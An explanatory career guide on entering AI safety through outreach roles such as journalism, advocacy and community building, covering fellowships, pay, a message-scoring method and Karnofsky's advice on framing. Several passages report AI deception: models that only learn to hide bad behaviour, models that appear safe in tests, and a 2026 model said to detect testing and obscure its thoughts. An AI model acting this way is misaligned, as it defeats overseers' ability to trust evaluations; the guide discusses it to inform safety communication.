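A former technical researcher who left in 2024 to help run a local AI safety group thinks far too few aspiring researchers consider other roles. The researcher almost turned the job down, and a year later judged it at least ten times as good as the alternative. The researcher says some research fellowships have fewer than 30 places for thousands of applicants. People who understand research would be especially useful as programme or research managers, by the same account, but rarely apply. The researcher also thinks trying such a job doesn't stop anyone from returning to research, but 80,000 Hours is less optimistic about how easily people move back.

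This is one person's success story, and readers asked for figures on how competitive the other jobs are, since people without a technical background can apply for them too. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, a freelancer describes having to do many things to demonstrate knowledge and commitment. The freelancer also doubts that writing in public, which newcomers are usually advised to do, is a good use of most people's time unless they want to work in communications. Employers can be short of staff and still be hard for outsiders to convince. Trained researchers have already demonstrated much of what employers want to see, so the case for switching is stronger for them than for generalists.

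The former researcher makes an exception for people with an excellent research record, and for those who expect AI to automate safety research soon and want to contribute while human researchers are still needed. The second exception favours people who can do useful research now. A student who needs three more years of training could finish after the time when human research matters most, so they have more reason to consider outreach.

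## Building the skills, getting hired and choosing what to say

Outreach takes time to learn too. 80,000 Hours gives content creators and organisational communicators different advice on how to start.

### Two ways to learn

A content creator learns a medium, builds an audience, and then introduces that audience to important ideas. Learning a medium requires a lot of output. 80,000 Hours recommends writing every day, even if only a few hundred words, and advises anyone whose monthly blog isn't working to try writing much more. It suggests first choosing a medium you enjoy, because people tend to do better work when they enjoy it, and then thinking about strategy. It is easier to gain followers on a new platform than on an established one. Books and podcasts suit complicated ideas.

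80,000 Hours suggests finding an audience by asking what type of person you understand better than most others who want to do good. It says creators don't need to cover important issues at first and can concentrate on whatever builds their reach and credibility. A beginner's article about AI risk will reach almost nobody, but writing about any subject is useful practice. Online platforms also provide plenty of data, so a video maker can test two versions of a video and learn from the result.

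80,000 Hours warns that people in competitive fields such as film may spend much of their careers making whatever sells. Even established creators might have only 20% of their time for socially valuable projects. Viewers who came for gadget reviews may also leave when the subject changes to AI policy.

Waiting also looks like a worse choice than it did in 2023, when 80,000 Hours gave this advice. Its staff now think AGI is plausible by 2030, and its benchmarks for a promising following are based on two to four years of work. Someone who starts today might not have much of an audience until 2029 or 2030. Newcomers who care about AI should therefore probably cover it from the start, even if their audience grows more slowly. They would learn the subject as they went and attract followers who want to hear about it.

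80,000 Hours advises people who want to do communications for an organisation to start on a team that is outstanding at the work, so they can learn from their colleagues. This team is often outside AI safety, because a top startup or agency may offer better mentorship than a small nonprofit. They can then move to a group that spreads important ideas, or run communications for an organisation that does other useful work. A personal website with good writing and design gives them practice and something to show employers. They don't need an existing audience, but they may have to unlearn some habits, such as chasing clicks, if they worked at an agency that rewarded it.

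### Starting in journalism

Journalists rarely need a master's degree, according to 80,000 Hours, and the debt is hard to repay on a reporter's salary. A beginner can start a blog, use the posts as writing samples, and pitch to small or local outlets before trying national ones. Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist who advised 80,000 Hours, recommends following each outlet's pitch guide and connecting the idea to current events. He also advises against sending a full draft, because editors often want to influence a piece before it is written. The first acceptance is usually the hardest to get. Reporters whom editors trust on a subject such as AI may later get more say over what they cover.

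The most direct way into AI reporting is the one-year Tarbell Fellowship. According to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism's *Fellowship* page, fellows spend three months in full-time, mostly remote training and nine months as reporters in a newsroom. Past hosts include TIME and MIT Technology Review. Fellows earn $75,000 to $120,000, and senior fellows, who have at least seven years' experience, earn up to $135,000. Most applicants need the right to work in the United States, the United Kingdom or Hong Kong, because Tarbell can rarely sponsor visas.

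The fellowship pays more than most journalism jobs. The median American journalist earned $62,200 in May 2025, up from $48,370 in 2021, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. A fellow who stays in journalism might therefore have to take a pay cut. Median pay was higher in related jobs, at $74,750 for public relations specialists and $76,910 for writers and authors.

The job outlook is also a little better than in 80,000 Hours' review, which cited 47,100 jobs in 2021 and a forecast decline of 9% over ten years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *News Analysts, Reporters, and Journalists* page lists 49,300 jobs in 2024 and a forecast decline of 4% by 2034. The Bureau expects about 4,100 openings a year, all to replace people who leave. Pay varies a lot by type of employer. The median wage in May 2024 was $46,640 for newspaper journalists and $77,460 for those at streaming services, social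 networks and similar media companies.

AI coverage may do better than the rest of the news industry because donors are paying for it. The Tarbell Center aims to give at least $10 million to newsrooms, media ventures and series about AI by the end of 2027 (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*). That would be enough to pay 100 reporters $100,000 each for a year.

### Starting in community building or advocacy

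80,000 Hours suggests that community builders start small by organising a talk or a casual dinner, and find guests through online AI safety communities or nearby computer science departments. People who already know the subject can facilitate a course for BlueDot or mentor for a similar programme. Part-time projects can also grow, as with MATS, which began as one run by Stanford students.

Students who want to run a university group can apply for Kairos's Pathfinder Fellowship. *Pathfinder Fellowship 2026 for Students* (Ogar, 2026) lists mentorship and money for group activities among the fellowship's benefits, and graduate students can also apply for a stipend. Experienced organisers who don't need a mentor can ask for funding alone, according to *Start an AI Safety Group with the Pathfinder Fellowship*.

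Would-be advocates may need to spend a year in another job before moving into advocacy. 80,000 Hours considers working for a legislator or the executive branch the most valuable preparation, followed by public relations or communications. Working on an election campaign or advocating on another issue, such as consumer protection, also builds relevant skills. People who can't change jobs yet can volunteer to phone voters or knock on doors. Meeting people matters more in advocacy than in most careers, and one expert told 80,000 Hours, "I'd rather you meet 50 people in DC than write 50 pages."

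Someone looking in early December 2026 has missed several of the main deadlines. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism closed applications for its 2027–28 fellowship on 22 November. If it keeps the same calendar, people who apply next autumn will start in a newsroom in September 2028. Kairos closed its summer round of Pathfinder on 28 July, though it has also recruited in November. The Generator Residency, which helps people launch a fieldbuilding idea within three months, had an April deadline.

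Two other programmes are worth checking. The Allbritton Journalism Institute runs a reporting fellowship that isn't specific to AI, and its *Apply for the 2027-2029 Fellowship* page was still up. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* offers three months of AI governance projects other than traditional research, and welcomes people with communications experience. Anyone interested in the GovAI fellowship should check its deadline at once.

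### Beard's three-month plan

Beard, who worked for a legislature in Canada before becoming an adviser at 80,000 Hours, thinks efficient and driven people from many backgrounds can move into AI safety within three months. Beard suggests starting with a couple of dozen hours of reading. The aim is to be able to talk to someone at a conference for half an hour and leave them thinking you understand the main problems and a few possible solutions. Job applicants also need at least a tentative view on how fast AI will progress and which organisations have sensible plans.

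The next step is to read job advertisements for the skills employers want, then test those skills in small projects. An aspiring writer might spend a weekend on a post about a think tank's report, and an aspiring organiser might host one event. Beard also tells people to apply before they feel ready. They might send about a quarter of their applications to dream jobs, half to their main target and the rest to safer jobs that build skills.

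80,000 Hours advises applicants to talk to people in the field, visit a hub such as London or Washington if they can, and publish their work, both to get feedback and to help their applications stand out. One of its writers, who has hired people, describes having 500 applications to read and moving on from any that don't attract attention right away.

Three months is tight. The 24 hours of reading would take almost seven weeks at the half hour a day that Beard suggests, so the steps have to overlap. *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact* describes a job search with 24 applications in 2024 and another 27 in the first four months of 2025. The 2025 applications led to seven work tests and eight interviews with five organisations, and the search eventually ended in a role. One search is weak evidence of the average, but newcomers should probably have enough savings or paid work for a year.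 Beard accepts that some people will need an intermediate job for about that long.

They should also be careful about unpaid work. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, a freelancer's account, mentions second-hand reports of people being exploited because they needed unpaid experience to get paid work. Some employers do pay applicants for their time. The seven work tests took 27 hours and paid $1,510, or about $56 an hour.

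### Scoring a message

Once communicators have an audience, they need to decide what to tell it. 80,000 Hours suggests comparing messages on four factors:

- **Importance:** how much good would result if the idea spread among this audience?
- **Neglectedness:** how little does the audience already hear about it?
- **Interest:** will the audience pay attention?
- **Motivation:** does the communicator want to work on it?

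The best message has the highest product of the four factors. Suppose a newsletter's readers are aides who draft technology bills for American state legislators, and its writer scores three possible messages from 0 to 5 on each factor.

| Message | Importance | Neglectedness | Interest | Motivation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could be very dangerous | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| An AI model can pass a safety test and still be unsafe | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 144 |
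| How to write a rule on reporting AI incidents | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 135 |

If the writer added the scores, the general warning would win with 15 points to 14 for each of the others. If the writer multiplied them instead, the warning would score zero, because the aides have all heard it before. A vital message that nobody wanted to read would also score zero.

The scores are guesses, and small changes to them can change how the subjects compare. If a few aides had not heard the general warning, its neglectedness score might be 1 and its product 125, close to the other two. If the aides were slightly less interested in safety tests, the rule on incident reports would come first. To check the scores, the writer could ask some readers what they already know or publish a short post on each subject. 80,000 Hours likewise recommends testing a small version before starting a book or documentary.

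The method is less useful to a press officer, whose employer chooses most of the messages. It also has no separate factor for harm. A communicator could give a harmful message a negative score for importance, but would have to notice the harm first.

### Messages that help and messages that may harm

In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, Holden Karnofsky (2023) explains how a true message about AI can do harm. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder now called Coefficient Giving, imagines someone trying to convince a friend that AI could soon be very powerful and that building it carelessly could be dangerous. The friend won't care about the danger unless they believe AI could soon be very powerful, so the conversation starts there. But that claim is also easier to understand. The friend accepts it, misses the danger, and rushes to help the right country or company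 build powerful AI first.

Karnofsky calls this the competition frame, in which the main question is who gets there first. In the caution frame, everyone could lose if the race goes badly. Both frames are partly true, but they imply opposite actions, such as speeding up and slowing down. Karnofsky worries most about people in and around national security, who are used to thinking about staying ahead of other countries.

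Karnofsky therefore has doubts about just telling people that powerful AI is important and may come soon, or that AI is dangerous, with little explanation of how. People who don't know why AI is dangerous may relax too early, for example because companies have trained their models to stop causing visible trouble, when the models might only have learned to hide it.

Karnofsky would rather people heard that misaligned AI could threaten everyone, including whoever builds it. That threat gives even the developer leading a race a reason to slow down. Another useful message is that an AI system may behave well in tests because it is good at appearing safe. Karnofsky compares this to Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean while hiding his drug use. Karnofsky also wants developers to have to show that powerful systems are safe before releasing them, and wants people to regard research on aligning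 AI as admirable and interesting.

The message about tests is now easier to illustrate. In 2023, Karnofsky wrote that AI systems did not yet really plan this kind of deception. In 2026, 80,000 Hours described Anthropic's Claude Mythos as an AI that can detect when it is being tested and can obscure its thoughts.

Karnofsky thinks successful communication should leave the audience able to defend a reasonable position in a detailed argument, rather than just repeat a slogan. This is easier to achieve with friends and regular readers than through a viral post, though Karnofsky allows that a skilled communicator might manage both. It is probably too much to ask of everyone. A voter can sensibly support safety testing without being able to explain how a model might cheat on the tests, but someone who drafts the law needs to know.

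### How outreach goes wrong

Mistaken claims can spread widely when they fit what people want to believe. In 2025, news outlets around the world repeated that 95% of companies' AI pilots were failing, and 80,000 Hours says the figure helped to trigger a fall in technology shares. But in the underlying report, 80% of the companies surveyed had never piloted a custom AI tool. A quarter of the other 20%, or 5% of the total, reported success within six months, so the 95% figure seems to count companies that never tried as failures. A communicator could have caught this by reading the report. The report also recommended the kind of AI tool that its authors were developing or selling.

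A careful article can still mislead through its headline, because many more people see the headline than read the text. 80,000 Hours encourages reporters to insist that headlines match their articles, even though editors may refuse. If readers keep objecting to a claim that the article never makes, the headline is a likely cause.

Reporting on what AI can do may also encourage a race, a worry that 80,000 Hours attributes to some people without giving an example. Karnofsky has seen something like it happen in several important cases but does not name them, so outsiders can't judge how common it is. A communicator can at least notice when an audience has taken in the capabilities but not the risks, as when officials leave a briefing asking how to build the technology first.

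Lawmakers' staff have little time, and 80,000 Hours warns that one badly run meeting may also make it harder for other organisations to get access or be believed. The group responsible may never find out, because an office that has lost interest can just stop replying. Asking a friendly aide for honest criticism is probably the best way to learn how a meeting went.

Community builders have a similar problem. They may put people off with a bad first impression or unsuitable advice, and the most capable people may be the easiest to lose because they have good alternatives. 80,000 Hours thinks people rarely give up on AI safety after one bad impression, but admits it is hard to survey those who never get involved.

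### Tact and candour

Tailoring a message is different from hiding what you think. Suppose an advocate who fears that AI could take over is meeting a senator who cares mostly about national security. The advocate can honestly spend the meeting on the security of AI chips. But if the senator asks about takeover and the advocate denies being worried, that is a lie, and it could ruin the relationship if the senator later reads the advocate's blog.

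Even honest tailoring can backfire. A national security argument may be the most likely to persuade the senator, but it also encourages the response Karnofsky fears, which is to build the technology before a rival does. The advocate therefore needs to explain why winning the race would not make the country safe.

80,000 Hours distinguishes between insiders, who work within established institutions, and outsiders, who try to change the political environment. Insiders have good reasons to be cautious, because they need allies who disagree with them about much else and need to keep being invited to meetings. Outsiders can reply that insiders only negotiate over what politicians already consider reasonable, so someone has to change what politicians consider reasonable by being blunt. 80,000 Hours accepts that excessive caution has drawbacks too, such as playing down a serious danger or missing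 an opportunity. It thinks most movements use both approaches, but rejects lawbreaking and violence as immoral and ineffective.

80,000 Hours' journalism review describes two cases of blunt advocacy that had different results. Some advocates of freer immigration publicly argued for open borders. Opponents now use the phrase as an insult, so the campaign may have created more backlash than support. In March 2020, the writer Zeynep Tufekci argued in the New York Times that people should wear masks, when public health experts were advising the opposite. The main US public health agency changed its advice the next month. Michael Basso, a scientist there who had already been pushing for masks internally, called Tufekci's criticism the tipping point. The agency might have changed its advice anyway, but the case suggests that a blunt outsider can help most when someone inside already wants to act.

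80,000 Hours advises people who want to work on legislation to keep a professional tone online, and those drawn to grassroots campaigns to reach a wide audience directly. Few newcomers can do both. 80,000 Hours also warns that applicants for jobs in government or Congress will have their social media scrutinised. People who might want such a job have good reason to consider this before posting blunt warnings.
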